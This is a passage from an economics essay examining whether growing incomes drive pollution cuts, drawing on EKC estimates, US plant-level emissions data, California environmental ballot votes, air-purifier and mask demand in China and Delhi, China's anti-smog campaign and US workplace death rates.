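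Barrett and Graddy (1998), in *Freedom, Growth, and the Environment*, also found a divided pattern, in which greater civil and political freedom significantly reduced some kinds of pollution but had no effect on others. They conclude that political reform may do as much for the environment as economic reform. But where freedom made no difference, they suggest that the fall in pollution at high incomes may not have been an induced policy response. Lin and Liscow later found similarly mixed results for water pollutants. Votes and civil liberties seem to help with some pollutants, particularly in poorer countries, but they can't explain every improvement.

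### Corrected data and a different curve

Arik Levinson, who helped build the model in which large-scale cleaning produces the curve, also helped show how weak the evidence for it was. He, Harbaugh and colleagues repeated the analysis of air pollution using a newer release of the GEMS data. In the original data, 76 of the 488 smoke readings and 92 of the 1,021 readings for heavier particles were obvious duplicates. For the sulphur dioxide readings they could match most confidently, the correlation between the old and new figures was only about 0.75.

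These corrections almost reversed the curve for sulphur dioxide. In the same cities and years, pollution now fell until income reached about $7,100, rose to a peak at about $13,700 and then fell again. With all the available years, the peak moved to about $20,100, above the income of any country in the data. Smoke still peaked at about $6,000 and heavier particles still fell with income, but those curves also changed shape when the researchers used other reasonable versions of the equation.

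The choice of countries also affected the results. Canada and the United States supplied almost a third of the sulphur dioxide readings. When they were left out, pollution fell steadily as income rose. In those two countries alone, pollution appeared to rise with income, even though their air was getting cleaner. This happened because the equation used a constant yearly fall in pollution, while the actual fall slowed over time, and the difference showed up as an effect of income.

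Stern adds a problem with the form of the early equations, which can predict pollution below zero. The usual remedy is to work with logarithms:

ln(pollution) = αᵢ + γₜ + β₁Y + β₂Y²

Here Y is the logarithm of income per person, αᵢ captures lasting differences between countries, and γₜ captures changes that affect all countries in a given year. If β₁ is positive and β₂ negative, pollution peaks at an income of exp(−β₁/2β₂). According to Stern, most estimates are not statistically robust.

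He also explains why people were wrong to conclude that pollution would soon fall when some early turning points were close to the world's average income. Most people earned much less than the average, which a small number of very rich people raised. Simulations from the 1990s that accepted the curve as correct still predicted that global damage would grow for a long time.

None of this proves the curve false. Harbaugh and colleagues accept that most countries may not yet have reached the turning point, or that a few monitors in a few cities may be too inaccurate to reveal it. They also found no evidence that growth necessarily makes the air worse. Brock and Taylor (2004), in *Economic Growth and the Environment*, are more favourable to the curve. They consider the American record unequivocal and the comparisons between countries less clear but "generally supportive". They also report that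 most estimates put the cost of controlling pollution in the United States at no more than 1 to 2 per cent of GDP, so people did not have to give up much for the improvement.

Even if the curve is real, it would not prove that richer citizens demanded stricter rules. In Brock and Taylor's Green Solow model, pollution rises and then falls even though the country always spends the same share of its output on cleaning. They also present a model in which regulation starts the improvement in cleaning technology. In that case, public demand could matter most at the beginning, by getting the first rules passed, and better technology would account for much of the later fall in pollution.

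### Fine particles

The particles that now concern health officials most are PM2.5, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and can reach deep into the lungs. Studies of them can measure either emissions, the amount that leaves chimneys and exhaust pipes, or concentrations, the amount in the air people breathe. Stern and van Dijk (2016), in *Economic growth and global particulate pollution concentrations*, note that earlier research suggested growth was more likely to eventually reduce concentrations of local pollutants than emissions of them. For example, a factory that moves out of town makes the city's air cleaner even if it emits as much as before.

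Stern's 2015 analysis supported the curve for particle concentrations but not for sulphur or carbon emissions. Stern was more cautious in the version published in 2017, writing that growth reduces particle concentrations only at very high incomes. If that is right, a poor country can't count on growth alone to clear its air within a generation or two.

More recent evidence from China is also weak. *Is the Environmental Kuznets Curve Still Relevant in the Modern Context* (2025) compares 151 Chinese cities. Only PM2.5, nitrogen dioxide and the overall air quality index had a statistically significant relationship with any socioeconomic variable, and each with only one. A study that tests many combinations can find a few such relationships by chance. Because the cities share a national government, comparing them also can't show whether voters make a difference.

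### Carbon dioxide and household waste

Even the early research behind the World Bank's optimistic 1992 report, by Nemat Shafik, found that city waste and carbon dioxide emissions rose with income per person at every income level. Stern writes that later research confirmed both findings.

For carbon dioxide, Stern again found in 2017 that growth strongly increased emissions. But in *Beyond Income*, which focuses on the role of energy consumption, Yenihan, Köseoğlu and Şanver (2026) find what they call a conditional inverted curve for 128 countries between 1990 and 2022. People generally use more energy as they get richer, so a curve that appeared only with energy use held constant would not mean that growth had reduced emissions.

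A rich country's emissions can fall even if growth pushes them up. Suppose that each 1 per cent of growth adds 0.8 per cent to emissions, while cleaner technology and new rules remove 2 per cent a year. Emissions would fall by 0.8 per cent a year in a rich country growing at 1.5 per cent, but rise by 2.8 per cent a year in a middle-income country growing at 6 per cent. Stern describes the difference between wealthy and fast-growing middle-income countries in much this way. The technology and the rules would cause the fall in the rich country, but its voters might or might not have demanded those rules.

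Waste probably kept rising for a different reason. Residents want no rubbish near their homes, and a city can give them that by collecting it and burying it somewhere else, even if residents throw away more every year. The people who live beside the landfill may object, but they are fewer and often have less influence.

### Harm to people who have no vote

Torras and Boyce think it plausible that governments regulate pollution more strongly when most of the harm falls within their own borders. City smoke meets that condition because the people who breathe it live near its source. They notice it quickly and can vote against the council that allows it. Carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever it comes from, so most of the harm from a country's emissions falls outside its borders.

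In a world of 100 equal countries, one country might be able to cut its emissions at a cost of $5 billion a year. The cut would prevent $20 billion of harm, spread evenly, so that country would gain only $0.2 billion. Even a government that responded perfectly to voters would refuse if they considered only their own benefit. They would have to value that benefit 25 times as much for the cut to be worthwhile, and at the surveys' elasticity of 0.59, that would require their incomes to rise more than 200-fold. If all 100 countries made the cut, each would pay $5 billion and gain $20 billion, but each would have a reason to leave the cuts to the others. Voters who care about people abroad would accept the cost sooner, and an enforceable treaty would solve the problem, but growth by itself produces neither that concern nor a treaty.

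Delay weakens the political route further. Carbon dioxide emitted today will still be warming the planet long after the politicians who allowed it have left office. Voters may also give less weight to distant harm. If they discount the future at 3 per cent a year, they would pay only about $23 now to prevent $100 of damage in 50 years. If they wait until the damage is obvious, much of it will be too late to undo. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that people deal with incomplete objectives by continually revising them as their concerns change, but this also fails when the harm appears too late for people to react.

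In Torras and Boyce's formula, each person's losses are weighted by that person's power. Foreigners have little power over a polluting country's government, and people not yet born have none, so even enormous losses to them can have almost no effect on what the government decides.

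## Why US factories polluted less after 1990

Records from individual factories are more useful than comparisons between countries for finding out why richer places often have cleaner air. Between 1990 and 2008, US manufacturers cut their emissions of the most common air pollutants by 60 per cent while producing considerably more. In *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining?*, Shapiro and Walker (2015) used plant-level data from the Census Bureau and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to work out what had changed.

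### Scale, composition and technique

A country's factories can reduce their total emissions by producing less, by switching to products that are cleaner to make, or by emitting less for each unit of the same product. Economists call these effects scale, composition and technique. Let X be total output, κₛ the share of product s in that output, and eₛ the pollution from each dollar's worth of product s. Total emissions Z are then

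Z = X Σ κₛeₛ

and a small change in them splits into

dZ/Z = dX/X + dκ/κ + de/e

The terms on the right are scale, composition and technique. (The last two are shorthand for changes across all the products.)

Suppose a country makes $50 million of steel and $50 million of furniture a year. Each million dollars of steel creates nine tons of pollution and each million dollars of furniture creates one, so the total is 500 tons. Output then grows by 20 per cent, which would raise pollution to 600 tons if nothing else changed. But steel's share of output falls from 50 to 40 per cent, which lowers the total to 504 tons. Both industries also halve their pollution per dollar of output, which lowers it to 252. The growth in output (scale) added 100 tons, the shift from steel to furniture (composition) removed 96, and the fall in pollution per dollar (technique) removed 252.

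A fall in pollution counts as a change in composition if steelmaking moves abroad, and as a change in technique if steelmakers fit filters. Broad industry categories can blur the difference. The category for steel mills covers 24 products, from steel wire to cold-rolled sheet, so a switch from dirty steel products to clean ones would look like better technique. Shapiro and Walker therefore divided manufacturing into 1,440 products.

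Even at that level of detail, composition barely changed. Emissions of nitrogen oxides, gases from burning fuel that help form smog, would have risen by 20 to 30 per cent if each product had stayed as dirty to make as it was in 1990. Instead they fell by almost 50 per cent, so technique accounts for nearly all the improvement. The EPA records emissions by plant rather than by product, so Shapiro and Walker divided each plant's pollution among its products according to revenue. They got very similar results from plants that make only one product.

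### The price of polluting

Factories might have become cleaner because of stricter rules, better production methods or foreign competition that drove out the dirtiest firms. Rules are hard to measure because there are so many of them. Around Los Angeles, economists counted 46 local air-quality rules for manufacturers, on top of state and federal ones. Shapiro and Walker reduced the rules to one number by estimating the tax per ton of pollution that would have made firms behave as they did. The number is an implied price because the United States had no such tax.

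In their model, a firm with l workers and productivity φ uses a share ξ of its labour for cleaning and the rest for production. Its output q and pollution z are

q = (1−ξ)φl

z = (1−ξ)^(1/α) φl

so its pollution per unit of output is

z/q = (1−ξ)^((1−α)/α)

The smaller α is, the more pollution a given cleaning effort removes. Shapiro and Walker estimated α at 0.011, using counties that first failed federal air standards between 1990 and 1993, where the EPA made polluting plants install cleaning equipment. At that value, a firm that moves 1 per cent of its production labour to cleaning cuts its pollution per unit of output by about 60 per cent.

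In the model, α is also the share of its costs that a firm would spend on the pollution tax. Because this share stays fixed, the tax can be inferred from revenue and emissions. If an industry's revenue stays the same while its emissions halve, the tax per ton must have doubled. The formula is

t̂ = M̂ŵ/Ẑ

where a hat means the later value divided by the earlier one, t is the tax, M is the number of firms entering the industry and w is the wage. (In the model, M times w moves in step with revenue.) By this measure, the implied tax on nitrogen oxides roughly doubled between 1990 and 2008, and the taxes on the other regulated pollutants rose at least as fast.

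Shapiro and Walker then estimated how emissions would have changed if one influence had changed as it did and the others had stayed at their 1990 levels. With foreign competition alone, emissions of nitrogen oxides in 2008 would have been about 5 per cent lower than in 1990. With changes in US productivity and export costs alone, they would have been about the same as in 1990. Changes in how consumers divided their spending between industries pushed emissions up after 2000. Stricter regulation alone would have produced most of the actual fall.

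Productivity played a small role even though more productive plants emit much less per unit of output. When a plant needs fewer workers for the same output, those workers go on to produce something else, which also causes pollution.

### Checking the implied tax

The weakness of this method is that other improvements can look like regulation. Anything outside the model that lowers emissions per dollar of revenue raises the implied tax, even if no rule has changed. The model also assumes constant returns to scale in cleaning, so it can't be used to test Andreoni and Levinson's theory that pollution becomes cheaper per unit to remove in larger amounts. If they are right, some of the reduction in pollution attributed to regulation came from the larger scale of production.

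Shapiro and Walker checked the measure against a known change in regulation. In 2003, regulators began to limit nitrogen oxides from power plants and large factories in the eastern United States with a fixed number of tradable permits. The implied tax on the affected industries in those states then rose by about 230 per cent relative to a comparison group that had followed a similar path in earlier years. So the measure responds to regulation, although it might also respond to other things.

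The comparison with carbon dioxide addresses part of that doubt. Carbon dioxide comes largely from burning the same fuels as the other pollutants, but American governments hardly regulated it before 2008. While the implied taxes on most of the other pollutants rose by 100 to 250 per cent, the implied tax on carbon dioxide fell by about 4 per cent, and factories' total carbon dioxide emissions changed little. If factories had cut pollution simply by using less fuel, those emissions should have fallen too.

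Cheaper cleaning equipment could still produce this pattern, because a scrubber, which strips pollutants out of exhaust gases, removes sulphur dioxide but not carbon dioxide. However, a scrubber costs money to run and doesn't help a factory make anything, so the owner needs outside pressure to install one. The comparison also controls for the country's wealth, because the same Americans were getting richer while their factories cut the pollutants that the law covered and kept emitting carbon dioxide, which it didn't cover. If higher incomes helped, they probably did so through regulation.

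### What richer households bought

People could also have made production less polluting by changing what they bought. An Engel curve shows how spending on a good varies with income. In *Environmental Engel Curves*, Levinson and O'Brien drew similar curves to show how the pollution caused by making everything a household buys varies with its income.

They matched American households' spending records from 1984 to 2012, in about 850 categories, to the emissions of the industries that made the goods. They included pollution from suppliers, such as the mills that made a new car's steel, but not the exhaust from driving the car. They used each industry's 2002 emissions per dollar for every year, so that the results would reflect changes in what households bought rather than in how cleanly factories produced it.

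In any given year, richer households caused more pollution than poorer ones, but less per dollar of income. At the median income, the income elasticity of pollution was between about 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the pollutant and the year. At an elasticity of 0.3, a household with twice the income causes about 23 per cent more pollution.

Average household income after tax and inflation rose by 19 per cent over the period. If households had simply bought 19 per cent more of everything, the pollution from their purchases would have risen by 19 per cent too. The figures from Levinson and O'Brien imply these changes per household instead:

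| Pollutant | Effect of higher incomes alone | Effect of all changes in purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Particles under 10 micrometres | +8% | −4% |
| Volatile organic compounds | +9% | −19% |
| Nitrogen oxides | +7% | −4% |
| Sulphur dioxide | +7% | +1% |
| Carbon monoxide | +9% | −15% |

Higher incomes alone would therefore have increased all five pollutants. The totals fell mainly because households at the same income bought a cleaner mix of goods in 2012 than in 1984. Levinson and O'Brien suggest that prices, social norms or environmental policy could explain this shift. Environmental rules may also have contributed through prices, since they make goods that are dirty to produce more expensive.

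Richer households chose a cleaner mix of goods, which accounted for between 27 and 68 per cent of the gap between proportional growth in pollution and the actual change. They may not have been thinking about clean air, and Levinson and O'Brien call the preference "possibly coincidental".

Changes in what households bought explain little of the fall in sulphur dioxide pollution. The amount of sulphur dioxide that went into making an average household's purchases rose slightly, from 117.0 to 118.2 pounds a year, while the amount in the country's air fell by 73 per cent. Almost all of that fall must have come from changes in how producers worked, including power stations, which supply both homes and factories.

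Levinson and O'Brien treated all goods as if Americans had made them with American technology, so their figures would not show a move to dirtier factories abroad. But they cite earlier research that found US imports were shifting towards cleaner goods faster than domestic production was, whereas moving polluting industries abroad would have shifted imports towards dirtier goods.

### Votes on California's environment

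Regulation explains most of the cleanup, but a country might regulate for reasons largely unrelated to its wealth. Grossman and Krueger's induced policy response requires people to support stricter rules because they have become richer. Ballot initiatives, in which citizens vote directly on a proposed law, give some evidence on whether this happens, and the votes are binding, unlike survey answers.

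In *Demand for Environmental Goods*, Kahn and Matsusaka (1995) studied all 16 environmental initiatives put to California's voters between 1970 and 1994. These included proposals to protect mountain lions and to ban pesticides that cause cancer. Voters passed six of the 16. The most popular, a $776 million bond for parks and wildlife, won 65 per cent of the vote, while a fuel tax to pay for public transport and natural areas won less than 20 per cent.

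For each initiative, Kahn and Matsusaka compared the results in 57 counties using

ln(F/(1−F)) = β₀ + β₁I + β₂I² + other factors

where F is the share of votes in favour and I is the county's average income. The other factors include how much of the county's income came from construction, farming, forestry and manufacturing. These stand in for the price of the measure, because a logging ban, for example, costs a sawmill worker far more than it costs an office worker.

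Fourteen of the initiatives aimed to protect the environment. In a county with average income, slightly higher income went with more support for 13 of them, and this relationship was statistically significant for ten. At the highest county incomes, higher income went with less support for 12 of the 14, significantly so for six. Most of those six would have created or protected public land. Kahn and Matsusaka suggest that wealthy people have less use for public parks because they can buy their own access to nature. They kept both conclusions in the published article (Kahn and Matsusaka 1997). The fall in support at high incomes does not fit well with the tentative survey result that willingness to pay rises fastest among people with the highest incomes, although nobody can buy private city air as they can a private wood.

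Jobs also had a consistent effect. Counties that relied on farming were significantly more opposed to ten of the measures, and counties that relied on construction or manufacturing were each significantly more opposed to seven. Farming areas did support a bottle deposit, perhaps because litter damaged tractor tyres. People with less education also tended to vote against the measures, possibly because workers who lose jobs in these industries compete with them for other work. Jobs give people bargaining power over a polluting employer, but they can also give them a reason to vote in the employer's favour.

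Voters seem to have understood what they were voting on. In 1990, the timber industry sponsored a ballot measure to compete with one that would have banned clear-cutting forests. Each factor that raised support for the ban lowered support for the industry's measure.

The effect of income itself is less clear. Counties with higher incomes also had more graduates, and by 1994 the correlation between the two was about 0.9, so their effects are hard to separate. County averages can also mislead, since a rich county might approve a measure because of its poorer residents' votes. Like the surveys, the voting data cover different people at different incomes rather than the same people as they get richer.

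Politics also mattered more than Kahn and Matsusaka's explanation suggests. Income and their measures of cost explained most of the differences between counties, but party registration explained about 13 percentage points more on average. *Voting Green*, which covers 29 initiatives in 13 states, found that support for the Democratic Party was the most consistent predictor of environmental voting, although income and education were also significant. Campaigns can also change the outcome, and *Environmental Voting in the American States* (2001) argues that their message may matter as well as their spending. Its examples are a 1986 California measure on toxic chemicals in drinking water, which passed, and a 1992 Massachusetts recycling measure, which failed.

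### The origins of the Clean Air Act

Many of the rules that Shapiro and Walker measured are based on the federal Clean Air Act of 1970 and its 1990 amendments. Earlier federal law required much less of polluters. According to Daniels, Follett and Davis, in *The Making of the Clean Air Act*, a 1955 law funded research and helped states that volunteered to act, but it didn't force anyone to reduce pollution.

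Public opinion changed quickly before the 1970 Act. According to Resources for the Future's *Environment*, Gallup gave Americans a list of ten national problems in 1965 and asked which three the government should concentrate on. Only 17 per cent chose air and water pollution, which came ninth. In late April 1970, 53 per cent chose it, putting it just behind crime in second place. In another company's polls, quoted in Salon's *Nixon's Environmental Bandwagon* (2016), the share who considered air pollution a somewhat or very serious problem rose from 28 to 69 per cent over the same five years.

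Income growth alone is unlikely to explain so fast a change. Even if incomes had grown by 4 per cent a year, they would have risen by only about 22 per cent in that time. At the surveys' elasticity of 0.59, willingness to pay would have risen by about 12 per cent. A small rise could lead many people to rank pollution higher at once, but probably not by enough to triple the share who chose it.

Later polls are even harder to explain by income. Between 1973 and 1976, a period of energy shortages, inflation and unemployment, the share of Americans who called air pollution "very serious" rose from 34 to 66 per cent. But when they had to choose in 1977, 42 per cent preferred more industrial production and jobs to a large cut in pollution, while 29 per cent preferred the cut and 18 per cent considered both important.

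Organizers helped turn separate complaints into a national cause. Gallup conducted its 1970 poll just after the first Earth Day, a nationwide day of environmental events. Denis Hayes, who organized Earth Day, recalls in KQED's *Earth Day* (2014) that people who opposed motorways, clear-cutting or pesticides hadn't thought they had anything in common. Afterwards, he says, they were all part of one movement. A movement makes it easier for people to act together instead of leaving the work to others.

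Politicians then competed for those people's support. According to the free-market Mackinac Center's *Earth Day Thirty Years Later*, neither Richard Nixon nor Hubert Humphrey talked about the environment in the 1968 presidential campaign. Daniels and colleagues report that in White House polls from around the time of the Act, the environment ranked behind only the Vietnam War and the economy among the public's concerns. President Nixon called for a stronger law, and Senator Edmund Muskie, who hoped to become president, responded with a stricter one. Daniels and colleagues cite a theory that this rivalry produced a tougher law than either man wanted. *The Nation Tackles Air and Water Pollution* (2019) also stresses competition between presidential candidates, who have the most to gain from causes with broad public appeal.

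Scientific knowledge also influenced the Act. The historian Oreskes and her co-authors describe wide-ranging discussions beforehand between scientists, officials and members of Congress, including Muskie. Scientists had already raised concerns about greenhouse gases by 1970, yet factories' carbon dioxide emissions remained largely unregulated for almost four more decades. Scientists' warnings alone were evidently not enough to make lawmakers impose costs on industry.

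It remains unproven that higher incomes led to stricter law. Prosperity may have made Americans more willing to respond to the science and the organizers. To test that, researchers would need to compare places with the same scientific knowledge and political rivalries but different incomes, and a single national law doesn't allow that comparison.

The rise in the implied tax after 1990 also does not show that voters were demanding more every year, because the 1970 Act set deadlines, required government agencies to carry it out and allowed citizens to sue. By 1977, few Americans named pollution when pollsters asked an open-ended question about the country's biggest problem, but the law still required the EPA to act.

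## Clean air bought by households and ordered by the state in China and India

Americans can press for clean air both as customers and as voters, so it is hard to tell which role matters more. Comparing China and India makes it easier to separate the two. Households in both countries have bought masks and air purifiers to protect themselves from very dirty air. Only India holds competitive national elections, but China's air has improved much more.

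### Air purifiers on both sides of the Huai River

If people in dirty cities buy more purifiers, they may want cleaner air or just be richer. Ito and Zhang (2018), in *Willingness to Pay for Clean Air*, used a Chinese heating policy to separate these explanations. In 1958, the government decided to supply cities with central heating, mostly from coal-fired boilers, but could only afford to do so in the north. It used the Huai River and the Qinling Mountains as the boundary because the average January temperature there is about 0°C.

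Half a century later, the air was still dirtier on the northern side. PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) averaged 92 micrograms per cubic metre just south of the boundary and was about 24 micrograms higher just north of it. Cities on either side were otherwise similar. Incomes, education and housing quality did not change significantly at the boundary, and few people had moved south to escape the smoke, partly because China's household registration system ties many public services to a person's place of birth.

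Ito and Zhang had sales records for 690 purifier models in 80 cities from 2006 to 2014. Some models had a HEPA filter, which removes more than 99 per cent of small particles, while others removed only gases and smells. About 60 per cent of the purifiers sold just south of the boundary had a HEPA filter, compared with more than 70 per cent just north of it.

To turn this difference into an amount of money, they estimated

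ln s = βxH + αp + product effects + city effects

where s is a model's market share in a city, x is the city's PM10 level and p is the model's price. H is one for models with a HEPA filter and zero for the rest. β measures how strongly cleaner air attracts buyers, and α, which is negative, measures how strongly a higher price puts them off. The ratio −β/α is the price increase that would cancel out the appeal of removing one more microgram. Sellers may charge more where a model is popular, so Ito and Zhang used only the price differences that came from the cost of transporting purifiers to each city.

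A purifier lasts about five years, so Ito and Zhang divided the ratio by five. The average household would pay $1.34 a year to remove one microgram of PM10, or $32.70 a year to remove all the extra pollution from the heating policy. They consider these figures lower bounds, partly because they assumed that indoor air was as dirty as outdoor air. That assumption exaggerates how much pollution a purifier removes and so lowers the estimated value of each microgram.

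The amount ranged from $0.49 for a household at the 10th percentile to $2.92 at the 90th. Richer households would pay more because they valued clean air more and were less sensitive to price. As in the surveys, this compares different households rather than tracking the same ones as they get richer.

### Masks in Delhi

Few poor families in Delhi can afford a purifier, and purifiers work badly in homes that let in outside air. Baylis, Greenstone and colleagues therefore measured demand with masks in *Is the Demand for Clean Air Too Low?* (2024). In the winter of 2018–19, interviewers visited people in the city's low-income settlements up to four times. At each visit, they offered a mask that filters out 90 per cent of fine particles at a randomly chosen price of 0, 10, 30 or 50 rupees, compared with about 100 rupees in shops.

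Almost 80 per cent of people accepted a free mask, but only about 30 per cent bought one for 10 rupees and about 10 per cent for 50 rupees. Averaged over all prices, take-up rose from just under 30 per cent on the days with the cleanest air to over 40 per cent on the dirtiest.

Comparing these two responses shows how much people valued the protection. If dirtier air raises sales as much as a given price cut, people value the extra protection at the amount of that cut. Because people wore masks for only 1.8 hours a day on average, a mask would lower a person's average exposure by about 13.5 micrograms on a day with 200 micrograms of PM2.5. People typically used a mask for eight days, so the researchers multiplied the result by 365/8 to get an annual figure.

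Before some of the offers, interviewers showed a two-minute video about the health effects of air pollution and read out a leaflet. People who hadn't received this information would pay an estimated $1.16 a year (in dollars adjusted for Indian prices) to breathe 10 micrograms less PM2.5, while those who had would pay $6.33. Both estimates are so imprecise that the true amounts could be zero, but the difference between them is statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that information raises demand than of how much people would pay.

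Demand may be low partly because poor people have more urgent uses for their money. Baylis and colleagues argue that it is also low because many people don't know, or don't have in mind, how harmful the air is. People with 15 years of schooling were willing to pay about $13 with or without the video, probably because they already knew about the harm. Among those with no schooling, the video raised willingness to pay from below zero to $3.41. Embarrassment doesn't seem to explain the low demand, because telling people that only 35 per cent of their peers thought masks looked strange didn't change it.

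Among people who had received the information, willingness to pay also rose with income, and was roughly 60 per cent higher at a household income of $23,000 than at $8,000. That implies an income elasticity of about 0.45, not far from the 0.59 in the worldwide surveys, although the Delhi figure is much less precise.

A public campaign had only a brief effect. In November 2019, the Delhi government began giving out five million masks through schools. Later that month, commuters in Delhi were about twice as likely to report wearing a mask as those in neighbouring cities, but the difference disappeared within about five weeks. People in Delhi did not become more willing to buy masks.

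### Cleaner homes and dirty streets

A purifier cleans the air in one home, and a mask protects one person. Buyers pay the companies that make these products, which gives the owner of a coal-fired power station outside no reason to burn less coal. Rising incomes can create a large market for purifiers while the outdoor air stays just as dirty. In terms of the four links, the demand reaches producers, but the producers who respond are not the ones causing the pollution.

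Even households that buy purifiers may not get much protection. Greenstone, Lee and Sahai (2025), in *Indoor Air Quality, Information, and Socio-Economic Status*, found that 24 per cent of richer households in Delhi owned a purifier, compared with 2 per cent of poorer ones. Yet the richer homes had only 10 per cent less PM2.5, and levels in both groups' homes were far higher than government monitors recorded outside. When the researchers lent households indoor air monitors for a month, those who answered the follow-up survey were no more likely to rent a subsidized purifier. Many didn't answer, so this result is uncertain.

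Collective action can achieve much more for the same money. From 2005, the Chinese government and the World Bank tested a heating reform in seven northern cities that charged households for the heat they used instead of a fixed amount. The project cost $18 million over eight years, or $2.25 million a year. Ito and Zhang estimate that households in those cities would together pay about $10 million a year for each microgram of PM10 removed, so a fall of less than a quarter of a microgram would justify the cost. The reform cut coal use by an estimated 19 per cent, which they calculate would lower PM10 by about 10 per cent.

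### China's campaign against pollution

China added PM2.5 to its national air quality standards in 2012. According to Tsinghua University's *When the New National Standards Meet the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), it published live readings for 74 cities the next year, and only three met the standard. The 74 cities averaged 72 micrograms per cubic metre, more than twice the limit of 35. In 2014, Premier Li Keqiang declared a "war against pollution".

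Air pollution then fell sharply. According to *China balances GDP growth with air quality*, from the state-run People's Daily Online, Beijing's annual average fell from 89.5 micrograms in 2013 to 58 in 2017 and 27 in 2025. 田 (2026), in *《中国空气质量改善的健康效应评估2026》发布*, reports an estimate by Peking University and Clean Air Asia that the national average, weighted by population, fell from 64.4 to 27.4 micrograms over the same 12 years. The University of Chicago's Air Quality Life Index, cited by AFP, shows a fall of 41 per cent in the decade from 2014.

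Much of the early improvement came from cleaner ways of burning coal. Qin, Chien and Myllyvirta (2026) point out in *China H1 2026 Air quality review* that PM2.5 fell by about 8 per cent between 2017 and 2019 even though coal use grew. The government was replacing small boilers, tightening limits on industry and requiring equipment that removes pollutants from smoke. These are changes in technique, like those in American factories after 1990.

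PM2.5 has fallen by only about one microgram a year since 2022, compared with about 3.1 micrograms a year from late 2015 to 2022, as the cheapest improvements ran out. According to Xinhua's *前三季度全国PM2.5平均浓度同比下降3.9%* (2026), the average for 339 cities in the first nine months of 2026 was 24.9 micrograms, 3.9 per cent lower than a year earlier. This isn't comparable with full-year figures because it leaves out the start of winter. In the region around Beijing, the average rose by 12.1 per cent to 37 micrograms. Qin and colleagues attribute a similar rise in northern cities in the first half of the year mainly to the weather.

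Some recent improvements in air quality have little to do with demand for clean air. In the second quarter of 2026, nitrogen dioxide, which comes largely from traffic, fell by 7 per cent in Chinese cities. Disruption in the Strait of Hormuz had raised fuel prices, and people switched to electric cars and public transport.

### Why the government acted

Public concern grew quickly just before the campaign. In January 2013, the US embassy in Beijing published a reading of 755 on an air quality scale meant to stop at 500. Ito and Zhang count an average of 158 newspaper headlines a year about air pollution from 2006 to 2012, then 1,327 in 2013. The amount households would pay per year to remove a microgram of PM10 rose from $0.53 before 2013 to $1.44 afterwards, and adjusting for higher salaries barely changed the result. At the surveys' elasticity of 0.59, incomes would have had to rise more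 than fivefold to have the same effect.

Monitoring contributed to this. Baylis and colleagues cite research by Barwick and others showing that people in China did much more to avoid pollution once they could see live readings. But the state wholly or mainly owns every Chinese newspaper, and it had already added PM2.5 to its standards before the embassy's reading. Its leaders may have allowed the coverage because they had decided to deal with the smog, so the new attention doesn't prove that the public forced the government to act.

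A government that can't lose an election may still clean the air to head off protests over smog, especially in the capital. Public demand could then influence policy without votes, but this is hard to measure because a government that acts early may prevent the protests that would have been evidence of the pressure.

National leaders also need local officials to carry out their orders, and those officials may want to protect factories that provide jobs and taxes. If promotion depends on meeting pollution targets, and public monitors make failure harder to hide, an official has a strong reason to close a dirty boiler even if local residents have no say over his career. Weak targets create less pressure, however. China's latest five-year plan requires the national average pollution level to fall only from 28 micrograms in 2025 to 27 in 2030. Qin and colleagues calculate that it would fall by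 at least 22 per cent if every city met the limit of 25 that takes effect in 2031, and that this would prevent about 300,000 deaths a year.

### Whether demand needs elections

India has elections and pollution laws, but its air remains much dirtier than China's. Gupta (2026) reports in *The Suffocating Cost Of Breath* that India's PM2.5 averaged 48.9 micrograms per cubic meter in 2025, not significantly different from 50.6 the year before. New Delhi's average was 82.2, three times Beijing's. Greenstone, Harish and colleagues (2022) estimate in *The Solvable Challenge of Air Pollution in India* that more than 660 million Indians breathe air that fails national standards, and write that clean-air policies have been difficult to implement.

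A country can greatly reduce pollution without competitive elections, as China did, and elections don't guarantee such a reduction, as India shows. This is compatible with the earlier finding that sulphur dioxide tended to fall as countries became more democratic, since a tendency allows for exceptions. China is also richer than India, and its government may be better able to enforce its rules, so comparing the two countries can't isolate the effect of elections.

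It is also unclear whether India's elections fail to transmit demand for clean air. If many voters don't know how harmful the air is, as the Delhi experiment suggests, politicians who neglect it may be responding accurately to what voters want. Better-off voters who have bought purifiers may also feel less need for a public cleanup. J-PAL's *Barriers to Public Action for Clean Air* describes a pilot study in India in which Baylis and Garg planned to measure what people would pay to protect themselves, then ask the same people whether they would take political action.

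In China, the main uncertainty is whether the government was responding to its citizens. If it feared unrest, residents had some power over it even without a vote, and their rising demand could have caused the cleanup. But its leaders could also have acted on medical evidence, or because they and their families breathe Beijing's air.

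## Safety at work and the rising value placed on life

Unlike a resident breathing dirty air, a worker who knows that a job is dangerous can refuse it or ask for extra pay. Economists can therefore compare the number of workers who died with how much money people wanted for taking the risk.

### Workplace deaths since 1913

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 23,000 industrial deaths in 1913, or 61 per 100,000 workers, according to the CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999*, a review by the federal public health agency. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) lists 5,070 deaths, or 3.3 per 100,000 full-time equivalent workers. For the years between, the CDC review and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Figure 5. Workplace fatalities per 100,000 workers, 1970–2013* give these rates:

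| Year | Deaths per 100,000 workers | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 61 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 1933 | 37 | National Safety Council |
| 1970 | 18 | National Safety Council |
| 1990 | 9 | National Safety Council |
| 1995 | 4.9 | Bureau of Labor Statistics, new census |
| 2013 | 3.3 | Bureau of Labor Statistics, new census |
| 2024 | 3.3 | Bureau of Labor Statistics, new census |

The drop between 1990 and 1995 looks larger than it was because the source changed. A count based on death certificates put the rate at 7.5 in 1980, when the National Safety Council's figure was 13. But every series falls steeply, as do the rates within dangerous trades. In mining, the yearly rate fell from 329 per 100,000 in 1911–15 to 25 in 1996–97.

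The rate has since stopped falling, although the economy has kept growing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal work injuries down in 2024* (2026) shows that it was 3.4 in 2015 and reached 3.7 in 2022 before coming down again. Many of the remaining deaths are hard for employers to prevent with better equipment. Homicides, suicides and overdoses made up more than a fifth of the total in 2024, and crashes on public roads made up a similar share.

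### How wages can pay for safety

Suppose one of the mills in the invented city employs 1,000 people, and its unguarded machines kill one of them in an average year. Workers could take similar jobs at a safer mill, so they come to this one only if it pays an extra $500 a year. The danger costs the owner $500,000 a year in extra wages. Guards would cost him $1.2 million a year, so he doesn't install them.

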